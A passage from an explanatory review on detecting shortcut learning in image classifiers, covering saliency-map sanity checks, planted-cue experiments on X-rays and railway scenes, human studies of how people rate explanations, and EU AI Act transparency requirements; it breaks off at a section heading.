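*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests for heatmap methods, which researchers had previously judged largely by how convincing the pictures looked. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so its heatmaps should change. The second trains a new network on images with shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of those labels. This network has learned nothing about how images relate to their true labels, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the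 correct ones.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative values to zero as it traces the output back through the network, failed because its heatmaps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Integrated Gradients, a relative of the method DeGrave and colleagues used on X-rays, had mixed results. After the team randomised several layers, the method's heatmap of a bird still looked like the bird, but the positive and negative contributions no longer matched those in the original heatmap. The heatmaps that changed least resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without a neural network.

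*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the result depends partly on the task. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation also passed. Passing shows only that a heatmap depends on the network, not that it marks the cue the network used. Auditors of road-scene models can also run both tests, because *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) adapted them to detectors.

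Another approach is to compare heatmaps with expert judgement. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) compared how well heatmaps and radiologists located signs of disease. Ridley reported in *Solving the 'black box'* that all seven heatmap methods did consistently worse than the radiologists on ten common conditions. For Grad-CAM, the gap was largest when the diseased area was small or had a complex shape.

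This is a good reason not to use a heatmap to show a doctor where the disease is. It is weaker evidence that heatmaps are unfaithful to the network, because a heatmap that misses the diseased area may accurately show that the network relied on something else. Saporta and colleagues also found that Grad-CAM located disease better when the network was more confident, which suggests that some of the errors came from the network. Experimenters who plant a shortcut know what the network relied on, so they can tell whether the error comes from the heatmap or the network.

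### A tag, stripes and a blurred background

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran the central experiment of this kind, reported in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks for three tasks: assigning X-rays of children's hands to one of five developmental stages, grading arthritis in knee X-rays on a five-step scale, and telling ten dog breeds apart. The training sets included 12,282 hand X-rays and 5,778 knee X-rays.

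They planted three cues, one at a time: a small hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, and a slight blur over the background. Each cue appeared in only one class. Among the hand X-rays, for example, only those of children in the stage just before puberty had the tag.

A network does not always learn a planted cue, so the team tested whether it had. They took images that lacked the cue and that the network had not assigned to the chosen class, added the cue, and measured the share that switched to that class. If 180 of 200 hand X-rays switch to "pre-puberty" once they carry the tag, the score is 0.9. The team counted a network as a shortcut network if it scored above 0.85, and as a clean network if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and every class.

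The team then compared three types of explanation. They made heatmaps with four methods and used TCAV to measure how strongly the model's output depended on concepts they had chosen. They also used influence functions to rank the training images by how much each one affected a given output.

### Confirming a suspected shortcut

For heatmaps, the team measured visual similarity, with unrelated images scoring close to 0 and identical ones scoring 1. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The ideal heatmap for a shortcut network would highlight only the planted cue. The table gives the results for hand X-rays.

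| What they compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: shortcut network's heatmap and the ideal one | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag: clean network's heatmap and the same ideal one | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Tag: heatmaps of both networks for images without a tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Blur: shortcut network's heatmap and the ideal one | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
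| Blur: heatmaps of both networks for images without blur | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |

The first row shows that heatmaps highlight a tag that the network relies on, but the second shows that they also tend to highlight a tag that the network ignores. With plain gradients on the dog photographs, the clean network's heatmaps matched the ideal one slightly better (0.76) than the shortcut network's did (0.71). An auditor who sees a bright tag therefore can't conclude that the network uses it. A tag has sharp edges, and the sanity checks had already shown that some heatmaps mostly follow edges.

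TCAV did better on false alarms. When the team tested the tag or the stripes as a concept, the scores differed significantly between the shortcut network and the clean one, and the clean network did not appear to rely on either cue. Influence functions also worked for a known cue, because more of the top-ranked training images contained it. But neither TCAV nor any of the heatmap methods reliably revealed the blur, even though the team knew it was there.

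An auditor also has to choose an image that contains the cue and explain the output for the class that the cue goes with. If an engineer explains the "late puberty" score of an X-ray without a tag, the heatmap can't highlight a tag.

To sort the networks, Adebayo and colleagues added the cue to images and counted how many outputs changed. This test was also the study's most reliable way to confirm that a network relied on a cue. It worked for all three cues, including the blur, and didn't require an explanation method. An auditor who already suspects a particular cue should run the same test, with a heatmap as an optional addition.

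### Discovering an unsuspected shortcut

Adebayo and colleagues simulated an engineer who does not know about the cue by comparing the two networks' explanations for images without it. They argued that if the explanations were alike, nothing would alert the engineer. With TCAV, they tested only the anatomical concepts a radiologist would choose, such as the wrist and the finger joints. The scores for these concepts did not differ significantly between the clean network and any of the shortcut networks, so the relationship between the tag and the output stayed hidden until someone tested the tag itself.

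The heatmap results are harder to interpret. For three of the four methods, the similarity between the two networks' heatmaps was only 0.35 to 0.39 in the tag experiment, which is fairly different by the team's own scale. But an engineer normally has no clean copy of the network to compare against. Heatmaps from two clean networks trained from different random starting weights might also differ this much, and the tables do not include that comparison.

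Discovering concepts automatically did not solve the problem. The team tried ACE, which cuts images into segments and treats groups of similar segments as concepts. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

The researchers also asked 200 people to rate networks that classify dog breeds from 1 (definitely do not deploy) to 5 (definitely deploy). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told only one of two groups about possible shortcuts. The table shows the median ratings.

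| Explanation shown | Clean network, not told | Shortcut network, not told | Clean network, told | Shortcut network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only the outputs | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the group that knew about possible shortcuts and saw TCAV scores gave the shortcut network a median rating below the midpoint. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective when the user does not know about the cue. That conclusion is fair if an effective method has to make people reject the network. However, people who were not told about shortcuts but saw heatmaps or TCAV scores rated the shortcut network one point lower than the clean one, while people who saw no explanation rated both the same. In an audit, that doubt could be enough to prompt someone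 to edit a few images.

### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the explanations contain more information than people notice, and criticised the similarity measures. In a test with artificial explanations, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.996 on the comparison for unknown cues, and ideal heatmaps scored 0.991. These scores are too close for the measure to show which methods would help an auditor.

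Their alternative replaces the human reader with a trained classifier. For each planted cue, they trained 100 shortcut networks and 100 clean ones to recognise simple computer-generated shapes. They then trained the classifier to tell apart explanations from the two kinds of network, using 70 networks of each kind, and tested it on explanations from the remaining 30 of each. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

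| Planted cue | Heatmaps, flat shapes | Concepts, flat shapes | Heatmaps, 3D shapes | Concepts, 3D shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small square in a corner | 0.80 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Vertical stripe | 0.83 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Noise over the whole image | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.57 |

With 3D shapes, the classifier almost always classified heatmaps correctly, even for images from an unrelated class without the cue. The authors saw no obvious sign of a shortcut in those heatmaps. Learning the cue had evidently changed the network's gradients everywhere, including on images without it.

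This finding about heatmaps is real, but it does not give auditors a way to discover a shortcut they don't already suspect. The classifier learned from 70 networks that all had the same planted cue, so whoever built the training set had to know the cue in advance. The method would be more useful if a classifier trained on squares and stripes could also recognise a network that relied on noise. Real X-rays also vary far more than computer-generated shapes.

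### Cues without a location

A heatmap is of little help with a property of the whole image, such as contrast or the pink tint in the skin photographs. It may even make such a shortcut look like sound medicine. Suppose a network's score is simply the contrast of an X-ray, which we can measure as the variance of its $N$ pixel values $x_i$ around their mean $m$:

$$V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (x_i - m)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial V}{\partial x_i} = \frac{2}{N}(x_i - m)$$

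The gradient is largest for the pixels furthest from the mean. If the mean is 0.5, a dark lung pixel of 0.1 and a bright bone pixel of 0.9 both get a gradient magnitude of $0.8/N$, and a grey pixel of 0.5 gets zero. The heatmap would outline the lungs and ribs, and a radiologist might well approve of it.

Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, looked for contrast and sharpness in the data rather than in a trained network's explanations. Both properties vary with the X-ray machine and its software. The team randomly split 46,894 X-rays of people with no recorded disease into two equal groups and changed the contrast of one group. A network trained to tell the groups apart could learn only the contrast, since the groups did not otherwise differ. The team called this network a "shortcut detective" and trained another for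 sharpness in the same way.

Each detective had to pass two tests before use. The first used a dataset in which COVID-19 patients and other patients came from the same hospitals and period, and the detective had to score an AUC near 0.5 at telling the two groups apart. In the second, the team planted the cue in one of the groups, and the detective had to separate them almost perfectly. The detectives passed, with AUCs of 0.47 to 0.56 in the first test and perfect separation in the second.

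The team then applied the detectives to COVID-19 datasets. On the public COVIDx dataset, the sharpness detective had an AUC of 0.84 and the contrast detective 0.81, although neither had been trained to detect the disease. On three datasets curated by medical professionals, the detectives' AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56. A COVID-19 classifier trained on COVIDx had an AUC of 1.00 on COVIDx images but only 0.57 to 0.61 on the other three datasets. A classifier trained on the hospital data from the first test had an AUC of 0.78 internally and 0.75 to 0.79 externally.

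This doesn't prove that the COVIDx classifier used contrast or sharpness, because the collection may contain other shortcuts. But a developer can run the check before training anything and plant other suspected properties the same way.

The contrast detective separated real X-rays from synthetic ones with an AUC of 0.05, which is equivalent to 0.95 with the labels reversed. If a generated counterfactual image changes a classifier's output, the auditor should therefore check whether a change in contrast caused it.

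### Hiding the part that should matter

Masking offers a different way to look for unsuspected shortcuts. The auditor does not have to name the cue, only the region that a sound model needs. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, applied this to 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection, and 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye from a dataset called Chákṣu. They trained separate networks on five versions of each dataset:

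- the full image
- the image with the lungs (or the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye) blacked out along their outline
- the image with a whole rectangle around them blacked out
- only the lungs or disc
- only the rectangle

The rectangle is needed because a black hole in the shape of a lung still shows the lung's outline.

For fluid around the lungs, networks trained and tested with the same kind of masking had AUCs of 0.85 to 0.93. For pneumonia, the lowest AUC was 0.74, from networks trained and tested without the area inside the rectangle. A simple model that used only birth year, sex and beam direction scored 0.60 for pneumonia, so the rest of the image gave the networks more information than these three facts. Networks trained on full X-rays also did better when the team hid the lungs than when it hid everything else.

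Some real signs of disease can lie outside the lungs, most clearly an enlarged heart, but also fluid at the edges. To check for such signs, the team asked a radiology resident with five years' experience to read a selection of the masked images. The resident found two of the 35 cases of disease in images without lungs, and one of those was an enlarged heart that was still visible. The networks were therefore using information that this reader could not use, which makes shortcuts likely but does not identify them.

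The results on the eye photographs at first seemed much better. Doctors diagnose glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, by examining the optic disc, and the networks also depended on the disc.

| Visible part of the photograph | AUC for glaucoma |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.68 |
| Only the disc | 0.78 |
| Only a rectangle around the disc | 0.64 |
| Everything except the disc | 0.58 |
| Everything except the rectangle | 0.44 |

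Heatmaps made with SHAP highlighted the disc as well, along with the edges of the photograph, which differ between the dataset's three cameras. But the sign of glaucoma is the size of the cup (a hollow in the disc) relative to the disc, not the size of the disc alone. The team therefore enlarged the visible area around the disc in the glaucoma photographs and left the healthy ones unchanged. For the networks trained on discs alone, the AUC rose to 1.0 at the smallest enlargement and stayed there.

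Those networks clearly responded to the size of the visible area. The network trained on full photographs never saw a mask, so it may use the disc differently. A heatmap can't show whether it does, because the cup and the disc are in the same place. Disc size varies between populations, so a network that relied on it could make more errors in groups with few patients in the training data.

### Methods that look for patterns across a dataset

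Sorting explanations for a whole dataset, as SpRAy does, avoids some of the weaknesses of inspecting them one by one. Pahde and colleagues compared several such methods on their planted cues. Clustering heatmaps easily revealed the X-rays they had brightened, even though brightness has no specific location in an image. A map of the network's internal concepts did not show the brightness clearly. The timestamp and the ECG noise were difficult to detect because they dominated the network's behaviour, and methods that search for unusual behaviour can miss a cue the network usually relies on. PCX, which displays typical examples of each way the network reaches an output, could still reveal such a cue.

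Every planted cue showed up with at least one method, which is more encouraging than the results of Adebayo and colleagues. However, Pahde and colleagues knew what they had planted when they looked at the groups. A stricter test would be to show the same groups to people who did not know, since viewers can misinterpret images that illustrate a concept.

Automatic descriptions could reduce the amount of manual inspection. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) apply this idea to sound recordings in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*. They extract the segments that explain a classifier's decisions, caption them with audio-language models, and use a language model to list the recurring concepts, which a person then reviews. They evaluate the method on datasets with and without a spurious correlation, as in the planted-shortcut design. SemanticLens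 does something similar for neurons in image networks.

Concept methods need their own tests with planted shortcuts. *Hide and Seek* (2026) planted a shortcut at 11 rates, from 0% to 100%. As a classifier relies more on the shortcut and less on real concepts, a faithful method should give those concepts less weight. On one dataset, a variant of a method called PCBM instead gave the real concepts the most weight when the shortcut rate reached 100%. *Probing the Probes* (2025) identified a likely source of other errors. The linear classifiers behind TCAV can separate images with and without a concept very accurately by using something that merely accompanies the concept. For example, a classifier that an auditor has labelled "orange vest" might respond to the gravel that track workers stand on.

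### Combining explanations with interventions

Counterfactual images are useful for discovering shortcuts because the auditor does not have to name a cue beforehand. *DeCoDEx* (2024) planted a black dot in the centre of chest X-rays, mostly those of patients with fluid around the lungs. When the researchers generated counterfactual images with an ordinary method, most of the changes were to the dot. They wanted images that showed the disease, so they considered this a flaw and built a method that leaves the dot alone. For an auditor, the ordinary method is better because it exposes the shortcut.

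*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) uses counterfactual images to repair the network. A "teacher" reviews the images, and the network learns from the feedback. The paper reports better results than other repair methods on five datasets, even though the shortcut was not specified in advance. The teacher still has to recognise that a change is irrelevant to the task, which is easy for a black dot but hard for a small change in sharpness.

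Generating images for every possible cue takes a lot of resources, so *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, first screens candidate cues on real data. It takes examples that contain the cue but whose correct label differs from the one associated with it, and checks whether the model outputs the associated label more often than when the cue is absent.

The same screening would work for X-rays. Suppose 500 healthy patients have a hospital's marker on their X-rays and the network calls 60 of them sick (12%), compared with 30 of 500 healthy patients without the marker (6%). The pooled rate is 9%, so the test statistic is

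$$z = \frac{0.12 - 0.06}{\sqrt{0.09 \times 0.91 \times \left(\frac{1}{500} + \frac{1}{500}\right)}} \approx 3.3$$

A difference this large would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 times, so the marker is worth testing with an intervention. Comparing different images does not show whether the marker causes the difference, as with the hurdles in the horse photographs, so the auditor would then remove the marker from the same 500 X-rays.

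An assessor could also use planted shortcuts to measure how often an audit team misses one. Nobody has this figure for the safety cases of driverless trains. The assessor would give the team a series of networks, some with a planted cue and some without, and not say which were which. If the team found all 20 planted shortcuts, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence, since $0.86^{20} \approx 0.05$. To show at the same confidence that it misses no more than 5%, the team would have to find 59 out of 59. These figures would apply only to shortcuts like the planted ones, so the series would have to include cues such as blur and contrast as well as tags. The assessor also needs independent access to the model, because a supplier may have an interest in favourable explanations.

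## How people judge explanations of a railway AI

An audit team can miss a shortcut because the explanation does not reveal it, or because the team draws the wrong conclusion from an explanation that does. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues quote the international standard ISO 22989, which defines explainability as the ability to express what influenced a result in a way that humans can understand. They add that the railway industry already uses explanations on production models, such as those that recognise trackside signals or find defects in photographs of wheels.

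The German project XRAISE (Explainable AI for Railway Safety Evaluations) studies how people use such explanations. According to TU Dresden's *New project* (2023), the Federal Railway Authority funds it from 2024 to 2026, and AI and railway experts take part. Romy Müller, an engineering psychologist at the university, wrote or co-wrote the project's review and experiments described here.

### Where heatmaps help and where they mislead

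*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 user studies of heatmaps. It covers only studies that measured how well people did a task, because people often like and trust heatmaps that do not help them. In 47 of the studies, some participants worked without an explanation, for comparison. Heatmaps improved performance in 26 of these, made no difference in 33 and made it worse in 14. These counts add up to more than 47 because a study could have different results in different conditions.

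Much of the variation depended on the task.

| Task | Effect of heatmaps |
|---|---|
| Find a bias or a bug in a network | Mostly helped |
| Learn how a network tells two similar kinds of leaf apart | Helped |
| Work out why a network confuses two similar species of fox | Did not help |
| Classify an image, with the network's prediction as advice | Rarely helped |
| Learn to tell similar species apart, with heatmaps as feedback | Helped |

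Müller attributes this pattern to heatmaps showing only where the evidence lies. If a network relies on a caption in the corner, the location reveals the problem. But if it confuses two foxes, it may use the same part of the animal for both, so the heatmaps look almost identical.

Looking for shortcuts is one of the best uses of heatmaps. In one experiment, heatmaps helped people recognise that a network had relied on an artefact, but were less useful for recognising that it had not, which an assessor needs to do to approve a sound model. Participants benefited from Grad-CAM but did no better than chance with Integrated Gradients.

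The review also describes several ways people misread heatmaps. They tend to assume a prediction is right when the bright area looks informative, and so they agree with wrong predictions. In one medical study, heatmaps led doctors to diagnose disease in normal images. AI developers in another study assumed the features behind correct predictions were relevant and those behind wrong predictions were not. In an audit, this assumption would make a shortcut look relevant. Some developers also stopped searching after finding one apparent problem in a few examples.

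The evidence is uneven. Only about half of the 68 studies reported a statistical analysis, at least 62% used laypeople, and just four used AI experts. In one of the few comparisons of the two groups, AI experts gained no more from heatmaps than laypeople did, but the task was to classify everyday objects, which requires little expertise.

Heatmaps combined with concept-based explanations did better than heatmaps alone in every study that compared the two. Müller cautions that researchers often design such comparisons to show off a new method.

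### Missed people near the tracks

An assessor has to judge a network's outputs before judging the reasons for them, and people do not find even the first step straightforward. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, Müller (2025) ran three simulated audits, each with 33 new participants. An instruction video explained that the AI's only task was to detect people and that it could not assess danger.

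Participants then watched 48 sequences of ten images, in which red ellipses marked the people that the AI had supposedly detected. There was no AI, and Müller had placed the ellipses by hand to control which people it "missed". Most of the sequences came from a collection published in *RailGoerl24* (Tagiew, Wunderlich and colleagues, 2025) and showed people walking, standing or lying in a shunting yard. Participants rated how well the AI had done from 0 to 100, first for each image and then for the whole sequence, and explained their ratings in writing.

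The table gives the average ratings for whole sequences.

| What the AI did | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked everyone correctly | 95.0 | 95.1 | 95.8 |
| Missed someone who was hard to see | 66.2 | 65.3 | 71.5 |
| Missed someone in plain sight | 53.9 | – | – |
| Marked an object as a person | – | 78.8 | – |
| Missed someone hard to see and marked an object | – | – | 65.1 |

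The position of the missed person had an even larger effect. In the first experiment, ratings averaged 36.3 when the AI missed a hard-to-see person in the train's path less than 40 metres away, and 81.9 when the person was outside the path and more than 80 metres away. In the other two experiments, the gaps were 42 and 40 points.

Weighting misses by danger makes sense when judging a whole train, and Feifel's miss rate for pedestrians does so deliberately, but these participants were rating a detector that had no information about the tracks. Suppose a detector misses people who crouch. One recording shows someone crouching in a distant field, and another shows someone crouching between the rails just ahead. Ratings like these would be about 82 for the first recording and 36 for the second, even though the fault is the same. An auditor who saw only the first could approve a detector that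 would miss the person between the rails.

Participants also judged misses less harshly when the person was far ahead on the track (62.3) than when the person was close to the train. Whether that is reasonable depends on the train's speed. A train that brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs about 390 metres to stop from 100 km/h, so it has to detect people from far away. From 20 km/h it needs only about 15 metres, so a detector in a shunting yard can detect people later.

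The ratings poorly reflected how long the AI missed a person. They fell when it missed someone in three images instead of two, but hardly changed for longer misses. For people in plain sight, the average rating was 45.3 when the AI missed them in three images and 54.3 when it missed them in all ten. This difference was not statistically significant, and the sequences varied in other ways, but a safety assessment should clearly distinguish a brief lapse from never detecting someone. Müller suggests that participants may have found it especially implausible for an AI to lose a person it had already detected.

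Participants may also have judged the AI by their own eyesight. It lost about 29 points for missing someone who was hard to see and only 12 more for missing someone obvious. Some leniency could be reasonable, because the people who were hard to see were often further away. But a person who is hard for a human to see is not necessarily hard for a network to detect, and is in just as much danger.

Some participants applied their own criteria instead of the instructions. Several wanted the AI to mark a pram because it might contain a child, which would be a false alarm under the instructions. A few deducted points when it marked people who were clearly safe, although the instructions counted these as correct detections.

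### A useful generalisation or an error?

Concept images require more interpretation than red ellipses. In a further experiment with 33 participants, Müller (2025, *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*) simulated a network that classified railway scenes as dangerous or not dangerous. For each decision, participants saw a heatmap and five snippets from other images that had supposedly activated the network similarly.

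The snippets matched the classified image to different degrees. The table illustrates each type of match using the example of a person walking on the tracks, and gives the average ratings for that type across all scenes.

| Type of match | What the five snippets show | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | People walking on the tracks | 62.8 |
| Generalisation | People doing various things on the tracks | 54.8 |
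| Wrong action | People standing on the tracks | 56.6 |
| Wrong relation to the tracks | People walking on the tracks and elsewhere | 39.9 |
| Irrelevant | People in blue jeans | 31.9 |

Müller had expected participants to rate the generalisation as highly as the exact match. A network that has learned "person on the tracks" should still recognise the danger when someone kneels or lies there, even if it saw few such images in training, whereas one that treats a walking person as standing has misread the scene. Participants rated these two cases about equally, although they gave clearly lower ratings when the relation to the tracks was wrong.

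They may not have noticed the actions, since fewer than 40% of their concept labels mentioned one. They may also have thought the best explanation was the one with the most similar images. Their written comments support this second possibility, because they criticized concepts for being too imprecise or too mixed but never for being too precise.

Their ratings depended even more on whether they agreed with the network's decision. An irrelevant explanation such as blue jeans got 44.3 when they agreed that a scene was dangerous, slightly more than the 40.7 an exact match got when they disagreed.

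This was not a mistake by the participants, because they were asked how well the AI had done its job and the instructions let them decide how to weigh the decision against the explanation. But an auditor looking for shortcuts should not use such a question, because a shortcut is hidden when the AI's answer is right.

It is also debatable whether the network should ignore a person's action. Someone walking off the tracks is in less danger than someone lying on them, so a preference for exact matches is not clearly wrong. The next study added a feature unrelated to the danger.

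### Five images with the same background

In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) tested 59 participants on 128 decisions each. A simulated network classified scenes with a person near railway tracks as dangerous or not. Participants first indicated whether the decision was correct, then saw five concept images and rated the network from 0 to 100.

The experiment varied four features:

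- the person's distance from the tracks (less or more than one metre)
- the direction in which the person was turned
- the person's action, such as walking or sitting
- the background of the scene

Each feature was either "kept" (all five concept images matched the classified one) or "varied" (only two or three did). The researchers tested all 16 combinations. The photographs came from a railway test site, where the backgrounds differed only in appearance. On a real line, the background can contain information that train drivers use to judge danger.

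If all five concept images show the same background, the network has probably used the background as a shortcut. A program selects these images because they activate the network in a similar way. If the network ignored the background, images with any background could qualify, and the five should show a mixture.

How strong this evidence is depends on the dataset. With ten equally common backgrounds, the chance that all five images match the classified one by accident is

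$$0.1^5 = 0.00001$$

or 1 in 100,000. But if 90% of the dataset comes from the same place, the chance for an image taken there is $0.9^5$, or 59%, and the repetition means very little.

The instruction video had warned everyone that concept images can be too similar to the classified image, which raises doubts about whether the network will recognise other images. It illustrated this with a network that recognises dogs. The ratings still showed no preference for varied backgrounds.

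| Feature | Rating when kept | Rating when varied | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 | 11.6 |
| Direction | 58.4 | 50.2 | 8.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 | 6.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 | 1.4 |

The first three differences were statistically significant, but the last, for the background, was not. This is unlikely to be because the study was too small, since the reported test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 3.1 points. Any average preference for varied backgrounds among people like these participants is therefore tiny.

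The average difference could also be near zero because opposite preferences cancelled out. Müller and Klausing checked this by counting the participants whose ratings for kept and varied backgrounds differed by at least 5 points. Forty showed no such difference, 14 preferred a kept background and 5 preferred a varied one.

The background affected participants' ratings only when the distance varied across the concept images. In those cases, they gave higher ratings if the background stayed the same, most clearly when the direction also varied and only the action was kept. Images with the same background but varying distances suggest that the network has learned where the photograph was taken rather than how close the person is to the tracks. Such a network would probably fail at a new location, yet participants preferred it to one without this fault.

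This preference is less certain than the general indifference. An analysis with five factors (the four features and whether participants agreed with the decision) tests 31 effects, so one or two would be expected to have p-values below 0.05 by chance. The interaction between background and distance had a p-value of 0.014, but the more complicated interactions were only just below 0.05.

Müller and Klausing suggest that participants may have asked which features matter for danger, an easier question than which features the network had used, and so ignored the background because it does not matter. Or they may have wanted at least something to match. People also tend to keep unimportant details constant when they explain something to each other, so a repeated background may have seemed like a sign of a good explanation. The study collected ratings but no written reasons, so it cannot show whether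 participants overlooked the repetition or noticed it and did not mind.

### From student ratings to safety approvals

The participants in all these experiments came from a university's participant pool, and none of the experiments tested safety assessors. Müller expects AI experts to pay more attention to what a system can do and railway experts to focus even more on danger. Train drivers also consider body language and intentions, which participants in the detection experiments hardly mentioned. Expertise would probably change the results but might not remove the errors, since the review found that developers misread heatmaps too.

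Simulating the networks let the researchers change the background while keeping everything else the same, which they could not have done with a real network. But the repetition was also unusually easy to spot. As Müller and Klausing point out, a real network might select only rural scenes or only sunny days without showing the same place twice. An assessor would find that pattern harder to notice than the participants found the repetition.

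Participants also gave ratings without having to say whether the train could run, and a rating of 55 does not correspond to a yes or a no. In the background study, they spent less than 45 seconds on each decision, on average. An assessor reviewing a safety case such as safe.trAIn's would have far more time, colleagues to consult and test results to compare with the explanations. The experiments therefore show how people tend to read explanations without special training, but they do not give an error rate for professional audits.

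### Training, written criteria and automatic checks

After the study on generalisation, Müller proposed teaching participants that networks can fit their training images too closely and that robustness is desirable. The video in the background study taught much of this, but only 5 of the 59 participants preferred varied backgrounds. The study had no comparison group without the warning, so the warning may have helped a little. Participants also had to apply an example about dogs to a railway scene.

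A more specific warning may work better. In the user study by Adebayo and colleagues, people who saw concept scores gave the shortcut network a lower median rating if they knew about possible shortcuts. Practice with feedback is another option. Müller's review indirectly supports it, since people learned to distinguish similar species when heatmaps showed them where to look. Trainee auditors could practise on networks with planted shortcuts and learn after each one whether they were right. The XRAISE experiments did not test this.

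Each additional reviewer of the same kind would help only a little. If each had the same 5 in 59 chance of preferring a varied background, a team of three would include someone with that preference only 23% of the time.

People do not always follow written rating criteria. The instructions in the detection experiments stated clearly that the AI could not assess danger, but participants rated it by danger anyway. Ratings also depended on whether participants judged a whole sequence or its individual images. When the AI missed people in plain sight, participants gave the whole sequence 53.9, while their ratings for its individual images averaged 69.0. An audit therefore has to fix in advance what people rate, or two teams could reach different results from the same recordings. Participants also started from full marks and could only deduct points, so an AI got no extra credit for a difficult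 detection. Müller therefore recommends a scale with a neutral midpoint.

For concept images, a form could replace the overall rating with separate questions. The auditor would first list everything the five images have in common, then record whether the decision should depend on each item. Someone who ignores the background because it is irrelevant to danger would at least have to record that it repeats. This addresses the error Müller and Klausing suspect, but they did not test such a form. Müller instead suggests adding a caption such as "being on tracks" so that people can see what varied images have in common, but this is also untested.

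If the dataset records where and in what weather each photograph was taken, a program could count how often each place and type of weather appears in the concept images and compare that with the dataset as a whole. If one station supplied 20% of the photographs but 70% of the concept images for decisions made there, the program would flag that station for closer inspection. It could also find an excess of sunny days, which a person looking at five images at a time would easily miss, but it could only count properties that someone has recorded.

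Such a count would avoid the problem of human interpretation, unlike the usual automatic scores for explanations. Müller found that scores for faithfulness, or for similarity to the areas people consider important, typically did not match how well people performed with the heatmaps. A developer therefore cannot use a high score as evidence that an assessor will understand the explanation.

After the program flags a station, the auditor can place the same person in front of a different background and run the network again. If the decision changes, the auditor has to judge whether it should have. A new shade of gravel should make no difference, but moving the person from a platform to open track might justify a different decision.

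## What transport law and standards ask for

The law for each kind of vehicle determines whether anyone has to run such a check before a train or car enters service. European rules for trains and cars require evidence of how well a system performs, how its maker developed it and what the maker documented, but not of which cues a network's outputs depend on. The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring that evidence, and guidance from Europe's aviation regulator comes closer still. But most of the AI Act does not apply directly to vehicles, and the aviation guidance is not binding.

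### Interpretable output in the AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change the wording of Articles 13, 14 and 15 or Annex IV.

Article 13 requires a high-risk system's operation to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". A deployer is an organisation that uses the system, such as a train operator. The instructions for use must also describe, "where applicable", any technical means the system has of providing information that helps explain its output. If a detector has no such means, its maker has nothing to describe. The maker could plausibly comply by documenting what a box on the screen means and how to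 read the confidence score next to it, without finding out whether the detector relies on platform edges.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight, and the people overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". A heatmap could be one of these tools, but there is rarely time to use it while a train is moving. At 100 km/h, a train covers about 140 metres in the five seconds it might take someone in a control centre to look at a heatmap. Heatmaps would be more useful for reviewing the previous day's emergency stops.

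Article 11 of the EU AI Act requires technical documentation, which under Annex IV must include the system's general logic, main design choices, training data and test results. It must also describe "the relevance of the different parameters", which is ambiguous for a neural network. The phrase could refer to the network's weights, but an assessor would learn nothing from a description of each weight's relevance. If it refers to properties of the input, the results of an explanation-based audit would provide the required information.

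Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which a maker can show with performance tests.

Article 10, on data, may be the best legal basis for an audit. It requires providers to look for biases in their data that are likely to affect people's health and safety, and to take steps against them. A training set in which everyone near the railway stands on a platform has such a bias. A provider could find it by counting photographs, and Article 10 doesn't require the provider to explain the network. But only a test on the trained network, such as painting out the platform edge in an image, can show that it learned to rely on the platform to detect people.

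The Act therefore requires an output that its user can interpret, but not evidence that the model had a sound basis for it. A green overlay on the track ahead is easy to interpret even if the network relied on the fence beside the track to locate it. Article 86 gives individuals a right to an explanation only for certain decisions about them, such as whether they get a loan, and does not cover an automated decision to brake a train.

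### Why most vehicles fall outside these duties

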